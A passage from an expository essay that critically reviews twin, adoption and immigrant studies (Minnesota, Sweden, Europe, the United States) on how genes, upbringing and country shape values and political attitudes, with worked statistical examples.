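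If contact makes twins alike, pairs who have had more of it should differ less. Bouchard and colleagues found no significant relationship of this kind among the identical twins, but they did find that fraternal pairs who had spent longer together in infancy gave more similar answers on the extrinsic scale (a correlation of −0.33 between time together and the difference in their scores). Contact later in life made no difference, which would be odd if contact were the cause. The identical twins didn't show the effect either, so the researchers attributed it to chance.

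They may be right, but the test was weak. With 35 pairs, a true correlation of −0.30 would fail to reach significance more often than not. The group had also added the religion questionnaire late in the study and posted it to many of the twins after their visit, sometimes long after. By then the twins had met, and Segal found that about 80% of the identical twins felt closer to their twin, or more familiar with them, than with a best friend, so they might well have talked about religion. As a partial check, Bouchard and colleagues added 16 pairs who first answered the questionnaire at a ten-year follow-up, after more time to influence each other. The identical twins' correlation on the intrinsic scale fell only from 0.37 to 0.35.

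The twins could also be alike because their homes were similar, for instance if relatives or agencies of the same faith took both children, but Bouchard and colleagues estimate that this contributed a negligible amount to the twins' correlation. Among 68 identical pairs, the twins' ratings of how much their two homes had stressed morality and religion correlated at 0.32. Similar homes make twins alike only to the extent that the home affects each of them, so the contribution to their correlation is the similarity of the homes multiplied by the square of the home's effect. Using the adoptive figure of 0.10 for that effect gives 0.32 × 0.10² = 0.003.

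The argument holds even if the adoptive figure is much too low. Replacing it with the 0.53 from biological families, which includes the effect of genes, gives only 0.09 of the observed 0.37. But the argument relies on adults' memories of one aspect of their homes and leaves out other things the two homes might have had in common.

The objection about recruitment is harder to dismiss. Segal, Montoya and Becker (2018), in *Twins Reared Apart and Twins in Families*, say that press coverage of the two Jims attracted other participants. Twins who are struck by how alike they are may be more likely to volunteer. Separated twins also find each other when someone mistakes one for the other, which is how all nine known cases of twins switched at birth were discovered. This favours pairs who look alike, but they don't necessarily have similar values.

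Segal answers doubts about any one sample by arguing that the results agree across samples. Five studies of separated identical twins, from the United States, England, Denmark and Sweden, found correlations for IQ between 0.64 and 0.78. This agreement is good evidence about IQ, but it doesn't show whether the correlations for values are too high.

A modest recruitment bias towards similar pairs would matter most for the comparison with twins raised together. Suppose genes account for 40% of the differences in some value and the home for 10%. Identical twins should then correlate at 0.50 if raised together and 0.40 if raised apart. If the bias raised the second figure to 0.50, the home would appear to have no effect. So the Minnesota results are better evidence that genes affect religious and political attitudes than that the home has no effect on them.

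### The Korean-born sisters

Separated twins raised in the same country still share its schools, laws and news. Pairs raised in different countries don't, but they are very rare.

Nancy Segal and Yoon-Mi Hur published a study of one such pair in 2022. Dolan (2022) recounts the twins' history in *Psychologists found a “striking” difference in intelligence after examining twins raised apart*. The sisters were born in Seoul in 1974. When they were two, one of them got lost at a market while out with her grandmother. She ended up in a hospital 100 miles away, then in foster care, and then with an adoptive family in the United States. Her parents handed out flyers and appeared on television but never found her. In 2018 she gave a DNA sample to a South Korean programme for reuniting families and learned that she had a twin.

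The sisters had similar personalities. Both were highly conscientious and emotionally stable, and their self-esteem was nearly identical. But the American sister held more individualistic values, giving more weight to personal autonomy and equality, while the Korean sister leaned towards what psychologists call vertical collectivism.

That term comes from a scheme that divides both individualism and collectivism by whether people accept hierarchy. A vertical collectivist puts the group first and defers to those above her, while a horizontal individualist wants to be her own person among equals. Triandis and Gelfand (1998), in *Converging Measurement of Horizontal and Vertical Individualism and Collectivism*, found the same four orientations in the United States and South Korea, which makes it more reasonable to compare the sisters' answers.

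The sisters' values match what one would expect from their countries, but they match their homes less well. The American family was stricter and more religious, and had more conflict, while the Korean family was supportive and encouraged personal growth. If strict homes teach deference, the American sister should have been more deferential. Perhaps the country mattered more than the family, or perhaps she valued autonomy because she had had so little of it. She had also suffered three concussions as an adult, which according to the news site ScienceAlert made her feel like a "different person".

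It is also unclear how much of the difference needs explaining. Segal and Hur could compare the sisters' 16-point IQ gap with the average gap of about 7 points between identical twins raised together. The same comparison is needed for values, on which even identical twins raised together differ widely. If such twins correlate at 0.45 on a value, as the German children did on one of Schwartz's dimensions, they differ by about 0.84 standard deviations on average, compared with about 1.13 for two strangers. The sisters might have given quite different answers even if both had grown up in Seoul.

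Segal and colleagues describe three earlier pairs of identical twins from South Korea who were raised in different countries. Two pairs were split between South Korea and the United States, and one between the United States and France. These twins also showed striking similarities, along with differences in ability and personality, but the researchers don't say whether their values differed.

### Jack Yufe and Oskar Stöhr

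The best-known pair in the Minnesota study differed much more sharply. Jack Yufe and Oskar Stöhr were born in Trinidad in 1933 to a Romanian Jewish father and a German Catholic mother, who split up six months later. Jack stayed with his father and grew up Jewish in Trinidad, then a British colony. Oskar went to Germany with his mother, and his grandmother raised him as a Catholic.

*Jack Yufe dies at 82* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that Oskar greeted his school principal with "Heil, Hitler" and that his grandmother warned him never to reveal that his father was Jewish. He joined the Hitler Youth. The newspaper calls this an act of survival, while Jewish World Review calls him an enthusiastic member. Either way, he was 12 when the war ended, so his membership is poor evidence of what he valued as an adult. Jack became an officer in the Israeli navy.

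Jack and Oskar first met as adults when they were about 20, at Oskar's home in Germany. The visit went coldly. They disagreed about politics and about the history they had lived through, and they parted expecting never to see each other again. Their wives kept in touch, and when Jack's wife heard about the Minnesota study, both brothers agreed to take part. One would not expect biased recruitment to bring in twins who had disliked each other at first sight.

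The twins scored similarly on the tests of ability and personality. Segal thinks they had also coped in similar ways as boys. Oskar became very pro-German because he was afraid that people would discover his Jewish father, and Jack, with a German mother to hide, became very pro-British. Segal's account implies that both tended to seek safety by siding with the people around them, and that the side they took depended on where they lived. If so, their affiliations and attitudes were contingent, while a broad value such as security may have been much the same in both. But this is an interpretation after the fact, and many boys with a dangerous secret might have done the same whatever their genes.

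The brothers eventually reached a similar view. Segal recalls a conversation in which each realised that he would have grown up with the opinions he now loathed if he had been raised in the other's place. Neither could be certain of this, but each had unusually good evidence, because his identical twin held those opinions.

A single pair like this proves that people with the same genes can have opposed political loyalties. We can't infer from it how often a different upbringing would produce such a split, especially since people remember Jack and Oskar because they were so extreme. We also can't identify which difference was responsible, because religion, country, language and the parent who stayed all differed. Answering those questions would take many pairs raised in different countries, and there may never be enough. James Shields, who ran the British study of separated twins, doubted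 in 1978 that such twins would ever be numerous or representative enough to provide the main evidence about either genes or environment. He valued them as "unique real-life illustrations" of how people with the same genes can develop.

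## Adoptive families in Minnesota and Sweden

The adoptive parents and children Altemeyer studied were strikingly alike in authoritarianism, but the Minnesota twin researchers wondered whether the resemblance would last into later adulthood. Another Minnesota project, the Sibling Interaction and Behavior Study, has followed adopted people long enough to find out. Between 1998 and 2004, its researchers recruited about 600 families with two adolescent children. Most were adoptive families, and the rest were biological. The adopted children had joined their families before the age of two, and on average before they were five months old. Researchers have questioned the families every three or four years since.

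### Attitudes past thirty

*Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* examines seven political and religious attitudes in 394 of these families, when the children were over 30. For most of the seven, both mothers and fathers had influenced their children by non-genetic routes, and genes also had an influence. So parents' influence can last a decade or more after children leave home, at least on politics and religion. The study of German children found no such influence on broad values, which fits the idea that parents can pass on opinions more easily than priorities.

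The design compares the parent-child correlation in biological families with that in adoptive families. Suppose the correlation for some attitude is 0.35 in biological families and 0.15 in adoptive ones. The 0.15 comes from upbringing, and the extra 0.20 from genes. Doubling the 0.20, as in the twin formulas, gives a heritability of 0.40.

This shortcut overestimates heritability when husbands and wives think alike, because a child then also resembles her mother through the genes she inherited from her father. If partners' political values correlate at 0.58, the figure given earlier, a true heritability of 0.40 would produce a gap of 0.32 between the two kinds of family, and doubling that gap would give an estimate of 0.63. Researchers who study politics therefore need a model that includes both parents.

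Genes had the largest effect on religiousness and social liberalism (permissive views on moral and social questions), while the parental environment had the largest effect on political orientation and egalitarianism. This may be because political orientation is partly an affiliation. A child learns early whether her family is liberal or conservative, and she can keep the label for decades without thinking much about what it commits her to. Among American twins, genes influenced the strength of party loyalty more than the choice of party, and religiousness is more like the strength of loyalty.

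Egalitarianism fits this explanation less well, because it isn't a label. The egalitarianism result also conflicts with the TwinLife panel in Germany, where parents had no significant non-genetic influence on social dominance orientation, which is close to the opposite of egalitarianism. The German children were younger, so one would expect their parents to have had more influence. Perhaps equality divides American families more sharply than German ones, or perhaps the ranking of attitudes would differ in another sample. I would not rely much on the ranking until someone replicates it.

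Genes and parents can both strongly influence an attitude, so the result for social liberalism does not necessarily contradict the American twin data, in which the home seemed to explain more of the variation in attitudes to abortion and gay rights than in almost anything else. Some of the variation attributed to the home in the twin formulas may also come from gene–environment correlation, which adoption removes.

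### From genes to opinions

Genes may affect political attitudes through general tendencies such as sensitivity to threat. In *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024) used the same Minnesota families to test whether intelligence is another route. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it was associated with a trait in earlier research. The weights for the cognitive score came from a sample of about 250,000 people. Even so, a difference of one standard deviation in the score was associated with a difference of only 0.24 standard deviations in IQ, so the score captures about 6% of the variation in IQ.

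Biological siblings differ on the score because chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child inherits. The home they share can't cause this difference, which makes the score useful. Within families, people with higher scores tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian.

The results for measured IQ were similar. Among biologically unrelated siblings, a difference of one standard deviation in IQ was associated with 0.29 standard deviations more social liberalism and 0.33 less authoritarianism. IQ was practically unrelated to religiousness (0.003). Even if the whole association with social liberalism were causal, it would account for only about 8% of the variance in social liberalism (0.29² = 0.08). Most of the genetic influence on social liberalism, and nearly all of that on religiousness, must therefore operate through something other than IQ.

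Edwards and colleagues also used the score to estimate the effect of intelligence without relying on differences in IQ that come from experience. They divided the score's association with politics by its association with IQ. After adjusting for the parents' scores, a difference of one standard deviation in the score was associated with differences of 0.18 standard deviations on a composite of the political scales and 0.30 on IQ. This gives an estimated effect of about 0.6 standard deviations on the composite per standard deviation of IQ (0.18 / 0.30), roughly twice the 0.27 from comparing the IQs of unrelated siblings.

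That calculation assumes that the genes in the score affect politics only through intelligence. Any direct effect they have makes the answer too high, and dividing by 0.30 more than triples the error. Edwards acknowledged the problem in PsyPost's *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism*, saying that some of the variants may not affect intelligence at all. Chance could also explain the discrepancy, because the standard error of the 0.6 is about 0.3.

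Education may explain part of the score's association with the political composite. When the researchers controlled for years of schooling and income, the association fell from 0.18 to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. If some of the genetic effect does occur through university education, that part depends on what universities are like.

*The Role of Pre-and Post-Birth Factors in the Transmission of Political Engagement* looks at how often members of these families said they voted, contacted politicians and attended public meetings, and whether they thought every citizen had a duty to stay informed and vote. The researchers had no data on the birth parents, so they compared how closely children followed their parents in adoptive and biological families. Adoptive parents' answers didn't significantly predict their children's on any of the four questions. On civic duty, the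 question closest to a value, parents and children were significantly more alike in biological families than in adoptive ones, which suggests a genetic influence.

But that was the only one of eight estimates to reach the usual 5% significance level. If the eight were independent and there were no real effects, at least one would reach it about a third of the time. The researchers call the results suggestive.

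### Voting and standing for office in Sweden

Swedish registers provide much larger samples and record both the birth parents and the adoptive parents of adopted people, so researchers can estimate the contribution of each directly. Here "pre-birth" factors are whatever links a child to her birth parents, including conditions in the womb as well as genes, and "post-birth" factors are whatever links her to her adoptive parents.

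Cesarini, Johannesson and Oskarsson (2014), in *Pre-Birth Factors, Post-Birth Factors, and Voting*, found that adopted people in Sweden were more likely to vote if their birth parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. Birth and adoptive parents contributed about equally. The adoptive home made more difference to people whose birth mothers didn't vote. This could be because most Swedes vote, so the home can do little to raise turnout among people already inclined to vote. In any case, an average effect of upbringing hides the fact that the same home can change some people more than others.

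A later study covered more elections and found a larger role for upbringing. The researchers' summary on the JOP Blog, *Like parent, like child*, reports that Swedes whose parents voted in earlier elections were 23 percentage points more likely to vote. Among more than 10,000 adoptees, post-birth factors accounted for two-thirds of the resemblance between parents and children, and pre-birth factors for one-third. The post-birth share ranged from all of the resemblance, for 18-year-olds living with parents who always or never voted, to none of it, for 50-year-olds who had left home and whose parents had voted in only some elections.

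This matches the twin evidence that family influence fades with age, but the two groups differ in three ways. A parent who votes only sometimes also gives a child less of an example to follow. We can't tell from these extremes how much of the change is due to age alone.

Standing for office is much rarer than voting. Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren (2017), in *It Runs in the Family*, matched 10,141 adoptees and almost two million other Swedes, all born between 1960 and 1980, to lists of every candidate in ten elections from 1982 to 2014. Their equation for adopted people is, in outline:

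chance of standing = α₀ + α₁ × (birth parent stood) + α₂ × (adoptive parent stood)

Each "stood" is 1 if at least one of the two parents was ever a candidate and 0 otherwise, so α₁ and α₂ are differences in probability. The estimates were 3.5 percentage points for α₁ and 3.4 for α₂. For people raised by their birth parents, the same parent supplies both influences, so the effect of having a candidate for a parent should be close to the sum, 6.9 points. The estimated effect was 5.4 points, and the difference was well within the range of chance.

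These effects are large relative to the baseline, since only 2.3% of non-adopted Swedes ever stood for office, but small in absolute terms, since more than nine in ten adopted children of candidates never did. The estimates are also too imprecise to show that birth and adoptive parents contribute equally. The 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 6 percentage points for birth parents and about 1.6 to 5.2 for adoptive parents.

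When the researchers looked at mothers and fathers separately, adoptive mothers had a large effect (5.9 points) and birth mothers a small one that wasn't significant (1.4). Birth fathers had a larger effect than adoptive fathers (5.7 against 3.0). Oskarsson and colleagues found especially strong transmission from adoptive mothers to daughters, which suggests that girls take their mothers as role models. It is harder to explain why birth fathers mattered more than birth mothers, and the difference may well be chance. A child gets about half of her genes from each, and only the mother can affect her in the womb, so if anything the birth mother should matter more.

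The researchers also tried to find out what the birth parents had passed on. Swedish men used to take intelligence tests for military service, and psychologists interviewed them and gave them an aptitude rating that reflected traits such as independence and willingness to take responsibility. Controlling for the test scores and the ratings didn't change the birth parents' effect. Education didn't explain the adoptive parents' effect either.

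### What conduct reveals about values

Records of who stood for office show what people did, which is a clear advantage over asking them, but they don't show what people wanted. Candidates count the same whatever their party, so a conservative candidate and an adopted daughter who stands for the socialists count as a match. A woman who wants power also counts the same as one who wants a better school for her village.

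Circumstances also affect conduct without changing anyone's values. Local parties choose the candidates on their lists, and small municipalities have far more council seats per voter than large ones. Among non-adopted Swedes, moving from a municipality with one seat for every 1,573 voters to one with a seat for every 209 raised the chance of standing for election by 2.4 percentage points. That is almost half the effect of having a parent who stood, and it does not imply that the move made people more public-spirited.

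Behavior can also make inheritance look weaker than it is, because it is an imperfect measure of the disposition behind it. In *The Perpetuity of the Past*, Lindgren and Oskarsson (2022) traced voting through as many as four generations of Swedes. If voting simply passed from parent to child with a correlation of 0.30, the correlation between grandparents' and grandchildren's voting would be 0.09 (0.30²). The actual correlations with grandparents and great-grandparents were considerably higher than such calculations predict.

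One explanation is that families pass on a disposition that only partly determines whether someone votes. If the disposition accounted for half of the differences in voting and correlated at 0.60 between parent and child, voting would correlate at 0.30 between parent and child (0.5 × 0.60), half as strongly as the disposition. Between grandparent and grandchild, voting would correlate at 0.18 (0.5 × 0.60²), twice the 0.09 that the simple calculation gives.

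Grandparents might also influence their grandchildren directly. To separate the possibilities, Lindgren and Oskarsson studied adoptees, who share no genes with their adoptive grandparents, and people born after their grandparents had died. They found evidence of both genetic and social transmission. But the disposition could be a sense of duty, an interest in politics or a settled, orderly life, and only a sense of duty is clearly a value.

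### Selective placement

Even a little matching by adoption agencies can make upbringing look more important than it is. Suppose an agency places children with families of their birth parents' faith, so that birth and adoptive parents correlate at 0.20 on religiousness. If adopted children correlate at 0.25 with their birth parents for genetic reasons, they will correlate at 0.05 (0.20 × 0.25) with their adoptive parents even if their adoptive parents have no influence on them. Matching can also make birth parents look too important, because they resemble the people who raised the child.

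Swedish social workers had guidelines at various times on matching children and parents by appearance and ability, and Oskarsson and colleagues think some matching probably persisted throughout. Their equation includes both sets of parents, which removes the effect of matching on candidacy but not on traits the registers don't record. They therefore controlled for many other characteristics of the parents, and then looked only at adoptees whose birth and adoptive parents had lived in different counties. Neither check changed the results much.

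Most of the Swedish children were between three and twelve months old when they joined their adoptive families. Any lasting effect of their care before then would count as a pre-birth effect, although it isn't genetic. The Minnesota agencies had less opportunity to match children with families because many of the children came from abroad, often with little information about their birth parents.

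### How alike adoptive homes are

Agencies also screen people who want to adopt, and often exclude those who fall short on financial security, mental health or marital stability, according to *An examination of early socioeconomic status and neighborhood disadvantage*. This screening could make adoptive homes vary less than homes in general.

Studying only a narrow range of homes could hide much of the home's effect. Suppose homes account for 20% of the variance in some value among people in general. If a study includes only homes with half the usual standard deviation, the variance due to homes falls to a quarter of what it was, because variance is the square of the standard deviation.

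| | All homes | Homes with half the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to homes | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Variance due to everything else | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Total variance | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Share due to homes | 20% | 6% |

Unrelated siblings raised together would correlate at 0.06 instead of 0.20, and a researcher might well conclude that upbringing hardly matters, even though a given change of home would have the same effect as before. A child raised in a home one ordinary standard deviation higher would still score about 0.45 standard deviations higher (the square root of 0.20). Range restriction therefore distorts correlations and shares of variance much more than it distorts differences like the Swedish 3.4 points, as long as the effect of homes is the same across the whole range.

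*Implications of the restricted range of family environments for estimates of heritability*, published in 1999, argues that the narrow range of adoptive homes had misled researchers about intelligence and antisocial behaviour. Studies that compared the averages of adopted and non-adopted groups had found large effects of the home, while studies of correlations within adoptive families had found small ones. The Swedish study of siblings separated by adoption compared averages and also found a large effect. Among the full siblings, 2 Minute Medicine's *Early child rearing conditions may improve psychosocial outcomes in adopted children* reports that 26.0% of the adopted ones had attended university, compared with 15.2% of those who stayed with their birth parents. Both results make sense if adoptive homes are mostly good.

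The 1999 paper estimates from two adoption studies that the restriction was about 67%, roughly what would result from taking only the top half of homes. By its figures, this would cut the apparent share of variance due to the home by a factor of 2 to 2.5. *Correcting estimates of shared environmental variance for range restriction in adoption studies* puts the cut-off even higher in the Texas Adoption Project, at about the 63rd percentile. That estimate assumes that homes follow a bell curve and that all homes below a sharp line are missing, but real screening is unlikely to be so tidy.

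In 2007 the Minnesota researchers tested the argument by comparing 409 of their adoptive families with 208 non-adoptive ones. Among the adoptive families, variance was 41% smaller in parents' problems of self-control, such as antisocial behaviour and drug abuse, and 18% smaller in social and economic status. The researchers found little sign of reduced variance in family climate, parents' depression or exposure to badly behaved friends. The reductions they did find had no effect on how alike adoptive siblings were in delinquency, drug use or IQ.

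Restriction of this size would matter less than the 1999 paper suggested. In the worked example, a 41% cut in the variance of homes would reduce their share from 20% to 13%, and an 18% cut would reduce it to 17%. However, the comparison families may have been unusually alike too. They lived near Minneapolis and St Paul, and only 57% of the eligible ones agreed to take part. If the most troubled families in both groups declined, comparing the groups would not reveal it.

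The test also didn't cover religion or politics. Agencies might favour churchgoing couples, or couples who want to adopt might be more religious than average, and either could narrow the range of these values among adoptive homes. A narrower range makes upbringing look weaker, so it can't explain why Minnesota parents still influenced their children's attitudes after thirty, but it could help explain why they seemed to have no effect on civic duty. Researchers could avoid the problem by giving a values questionnaire to adopted Swedes and to their siblings who stayed with their birth parents, since that comparison would include homes that no agency had approved.

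## Immigrants and their children: how long the country of origin lasts

Adoption usually changes a child's family, while a woman who migrates as an adult changes country after her upbringing is over. If her values depend on her present surroundings, she should gradually come to resemble her new neighbours. If they depend on her upbringing, she should still resemble the people she left, and her children may too.

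### Twenty years in a new country

*The Evolution of First-Generation Immigrants' Political Preferences in Western Europe* (Gonnot, 2020) looked for such a change in the European Social Survey rounds from 2010 to 2018. It compared about 12,000 immigrants in 16 countries with 115,000 natives whose parents were also born in the country. The questions covered redistribution, gay rights, European unification, immigration and trust in the national parliament.

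After adjustment for age, education, religiosity and other circumstances, immigrants differed from natives by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations on four of the five questions. They were less accepting of gay people, but trusted parliament more and were more supportive of European unification and of admitting other immigrants. The gap on redistribution was only 0.05. Immigrants who had lived in the country for twenty years differed from natives about 40% less than new arrivals did.

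The initial gaps are modest compared with the difference between two randomly chosen people (about 1.13 standard deviations), and more than half of the average gap remains after twenty years. The questions differ widely around this average, even in Gonnot's unadjusted figures. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Question (scale) | Natives | Immigrants, under 20 years' residence | Immigrants, over 20 years' residence | How much smaller the gap is |
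|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people free to live as they wish (0–4) | 3.26 | 2.78 | 2.88 | 21% |
| Trust in parliament (0–10) | 4.41 | 5.41 | 4.96 | 45% |
| Admitting immigrants (0–3) | 1.90 | 2.14 | 2.00 | 58% |
| European unification (0–10) | 5.09 | 5.86 | 5.12 | 96% |
| Reducing income differences (0–4) | 2.86 | 2.80 | 2.86 | 100% |

In the adjusted figures, the gap between immigrants and natives on redistribution closed within 5 to 10 years, and the gap on European unification closed after about 20. Immigrants' attitudes to gay rights showed no significant change before 20 years, and their trust in parliament took more than 45 years to reach the natives' level. Gonnot suggests that views on redistribution adjust quickly because immigrants gain access to welfare benefits once they have permanent residence, while views on gay rights have deeper religious and cultural roots. Muslim immigrants'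 support for gay rights stayed about one point lower however long they had lived in the country.

To test whether immigrants drift towards the outlook of the country they live in or towards a general Western European one, Gonnot related their attitudes to the natives' average in the same country, separately for those who had lived there for less and more than 15 years. The link was more than twice as strong among the longer-settled for gay rights, 1.7 times as strong for immigration, and 1.2 times as strong for trust in parliament. It was no stronger for redistribution or European unification. A woman's views on gay rights therefore seem to depend on whether she settles in Sweden or Austria, and more so the longer she stays. In *From landing to arrival*, Messing and Ságvári likewise conclude from data on 13 Western European countries that immigrants' attitudes to institutions depend more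 on where they settled than on where they came from.

*The Attitudes and Values of Migrants* (Hammar, 2021) comes closer to measuring broad values than studies of attitudes to parliament or the European Union do. It uses survey questions on what non-European migrants in Sweden consider important. After about ten years there, migrants gave family, leisure and politics the same importance as the average Swede. About half the gap remained on religion, freedom of choice and trust. Hammar calls this analysis preliminary and descriptive, so the ten-year figure is only a rough guide.

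*Integration gaps persist despite immigrants' value assimilation* (2025) examines the values defined by Schwartz among 20,796 immigrants in 27 EU countries. Immigrants scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than comparable natives on conservation and 0.24 higher on self-enhancement. Both gaps were smaller among immigrants who had spent a larger share of their lives in the new country. A one standard deviation increase in that share was associated with scores about 0.10 lower on conservation and 0.08 lower on self-enhancement.

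If these immigrants really care less about conservation, their openness-to-change scores should rise, but they rose by only 0.03. Immigrants also scored slightly higher than natives on self-transcendence, the opposite of self-enhancement. People who rate themselves above average on two opposed goals may be more willing to tick "very much like me", so some of the gap, and some of its narrowing, could reflect how people answer the questionnaire.

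### What can pass for a change of mind

Gonnot and the 2025 study compared recent immigrants with long-settled ones rather than following the same people over time, so the two groups can differ even if nobody has changed.

Long-settled immigrants may look more like natives than newcomers do partly because the two groups arrived at different times. In a 2015 survey, people with thirty years of residence arrived in about 1985. Most of them may have come from neighbouring countries, while the arrivals of 2010 may have come from further away. Gonnot says he cannot fully control for this.

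Comparing immigrants by years of residence can also understate how much their values have changed, because values in their home country may have changed since they left. *Sociodemographic Factors Influence Cultural Values* (Park, Joo and colleagues, 2015) discusses this possibility for Koreans in Los Angeles, who on average had left in 1994. By 2010, income per head in South Korea had more than doubled, and far more people were going on to higher education. If values there also moved closer to American norms, earlier emigrants started further from those norms than later ones, and the comparison would miss some of their change.

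Return migration is a bigger worry, because close to half of an arriving group in Europe leaves within ten years, according to an estimate Gonnot cites. If half of 100 immigrants differ from natives by 0.2 points on some scale and the other half by 0.6, the average gap is 0.4. If 15 of the first half and 35 of the second then go home, the average gap among the 50 who stay is 0.32, a fifth smaller, even though no one's views have changed.

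Gonnot gives two reasons to doubt that emigration explains the convergence. First, immigrants from poor countries account for nearly all of it, and they are the least likely to leave. In Norway, fewer than 30% of immigrants from rich OECD countries stay, compared with more than 75% of those from non-Western countries. Second, most people who leave do so within a few years, whereas the gaps go on narrowing for decades. These arguments work well for attitudes to gay rights and trust in parliament, which change late. Gonnot concedes that they don't help with attitudes to redistribution, where the gap closes during the years when most leavers go. The arguments also don't address people who never left their country of origin because they were content there.

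Natives change too, so the gap between them and immigrants is an imperfect measure of how immigrants change. If natives became more accepting of gay people over twenty years, an immigrant who remained equally far from them would have become more accepting by the same amount. So the persistent gap on gay rights doesn't show that immigrants' attitudes stayed the same.

### Age at arrival

The 2025 study's measure is the share of life spent in the new country, which is the same for a woman of forty who arrived at twenty and a woman of twenty who arrived at ten. The new country could have affected the two women very differently if children absorb a culture more readily than adults.

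*Evidence for a Sensitive Period for Acculturation* (Cheung, Chudek and Heine, 2011) tested this on 232 immigrants from Hong Kong to Vancouver. They had arrived at ages 1 to 50 and had lived in Canada for 2 to 39 years. They filled in a questionnaire on how far they identified with their heritage culture and with North American culture, the latter measured by items such as "I enjoy typical North American jokes and humor".

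The gain in identification per year in Canada was smaller for people who had arrived when older, falling by 0.003 points for each additional year of age at arrival. The gain was about zero for people who had arrived at 25, so on this estimate someone who arrived at five gained roughly 0.06 points a year, or 0.6 in a decade, on a scale that runs to 9. The gain was statistically significant only for people who had arrived before about 14 and a half. Identification with Chinese culture depended on neither age at arrival nor years in Canada.

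Cheung and colleagues take this as evidence for a sensitive period, a stage of life when people are especially able to take on a culture, much as children are especially able to learn languages. But they modeled the annual gain as declining in a straight line with age at arrival, so their analysis couldn't detect a sudden drop at any age. Fourteen and a half is only the age at which the gain becomes too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size, and a larger sample would probably have put it later.

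Everyone in the sample was also at least 18, so anyone who arrived at five had been in Canada for 13 years or more, while someone who arrived at thirty might have been there for two. The study has no data on the young arrivals' first decade, when one would expect them to change most. People who come as children also go to Canadian schools and play in Canadian teams, as the researchers point out, so they may identify with Canada more because they see more of it.

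The result didn't hold up in a broader group. *US Immigrants’ Patterns of Acculturation are Sensitive to Their Age* (Chudek 2015) reports a later test by the same researchers with 569 immigrants to the United States. Acculturation again increased with years in the country and was higher among people who had arrived younger, but the rate of increase did not depend on age at arrival.

Identifying with a country may not require any change in values. Gonnot repeated his analysis of attitudes without the quarter of immigrants who had arrived before age 15. Convergence became slightly weaker on gay rights and European unification and hardly changed on the other questions, so adults can change their political attitudes after a move. A sensitive period, if one exists, probably affects whether someone feels Canadian more than what she thinks about the welfare state.

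### Daughters of immigrants

Children born after the move never lived in their parents' country of origin, so they show more clearly what families pass on from it. Messing and Ságvári found that the second generation's values and attitudes were very similar to those of natives in the 13 countries they studied. But an average for the whole second generation can hide differences between, say, the daughters of Turks and the daughters of Poles.

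Fernández and Fogli (2009), in *Culture*, compared American women according to where their parents were born. The women were 30 to 40 years old in the 1970 census and had all been born in the United States. The researchers gave each woman two figures from her parents' country: the share of women there who had worked in the past, and the number of children women there had typically had. In outline, their equation for work was:

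woman's work = β₀ + β₁ × (share of women who worked in her parents' country) + her own circumstances

The share of Italian women who worked depended on Italian wages and laws as well as on what Italians thought women should do. An Italian immigrant's daughter in Chicago isn't subject to those wages or laws. If women worked more when their parents came from countries where more women worked (a positive β₁), beliefs about women's roles are a likely reason.

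β₁ was positive, and so was the corresponding figure for number of children, even among women with similar education and similar husbands. That is a demanding test. Parents who think a wife should stay at home may also see little point in sending a daughter to college, and holding education constant removes that part of their influence. In the working-paper version, Fernández and Fogli (2005) add that the effects were stronger for ethnic groups whose members tended to live in the same neighbourhoods. So some of what looks like parental influence may come from the neighbours.

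The result for fertility is more secure than the one for work. In *Culture*, a replication, Gay (2023) confirmed the original calculations but could not reproduce the finding on work when he drew other samples from the same population of women. One possible reason is that every daughter of Italians gets the same figure for Italy, so the evidence comes from comparing countries of ancestry, which are far fewer than the women.

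### Opinions on redistribution

Luttmer and Singhal (2011), in *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution*, applied the same idea to an attitude, support for redistribution. They compared immigrants living in the same country, adjusted for their economic position, and related their support to the average in their countries of birth. Immigrants from countries that favoured redistribution continued to favour it and were more likely to vote for parties that promised it. The effect was as large as that of their own household income. It was weaker among immigrants who had been in the country longer, but it persisted strongly in immigrants' children.

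This result is compatible with Gonnot's finding that immigrants and natives agreed on redistribution, on average, after 5 to 10 years, because a small average gap doesn't mean that origin has stopped mattering. If half of a country's immigrants come from places more favourable to redistribution than their new country, and half from places less favourable, their average can match the natives' when they arrive and still match forty years later, even if every one of them keeps the views of their country of origin.

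Hammar's results do disagree with Luttmer and Singhal's. In a worldwide sample, he found that people from more individualistic countries wanted less redistribution, but only if they had moved fairly recently. The culture of origin had no statistically significant effect on the second generation or on people who had migrated before the age of ten. Hammar measured the origin country's individualism, while Luttmer and Singhal measured its opinion of redistribution itself. Their measure is more direct and should pick up weaker effects, which is a reason to give their result more weight. Hammar's non-significant results may also reflect a small effect rather than none.

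### Four generations in America

A family's country of origin could influence its children's values but not its great-grandchildren's. Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2019), in *Culture*, tracked 24 attitudes across four generations of Americans of British, German, Irish, Italian, Polish, Scandinavian and Mexican origin. The data came from the General Social Survey, which has questioned American adults repeatedly since the 1970s.

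No survey has interviewed four generations of the same families about such things, so the researchers assembled what they call a synthetic dynasty. For Italians, it starts with immigrants born in about 1892 to 1916. Americans born in 1917 to 1941 with at least one immigrant parent stand in for their children. The grandchildren are people born in 1942 to 1966, and the great-grandchildren people born after that. This keeps the descendants of people who came before the First World War apart from the children of people who came in the 1980s, who left a different Italy. (The researchers did have to add some immigrants born in 1917 to 1941 to the first generation, because so few of the older ones were left to interview.)

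For each generation, the researchers measured how far attitudes were from the average among Americans of European descent whose families had been in the country for at least four generations. They counted an ethnic group as converging on an attitude if this distance had at least halved.

Attitudes to cooperation (beliefs about whether other people are trustworthy, fair and helpful) changed slowly at first but had changed the most by the fourth generation. The distance had halved in only 33% of cases by the second generation, but in 81% by the fourth. For sexual morality the figure was 43% in both generations, and for views on government and politics it fell from 43% to 38%. A researcher who stopped at the children of immigrants, as most had, would have concluded that trust was among the most persistent attitudes.

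Giavazzi and colleagues explain the differences with a model in which a child weighs what she gains by adopting the majority's attitude against what it costs her. In simplified notation, she adopts it if

(1 − q)M − qm > dτ + z

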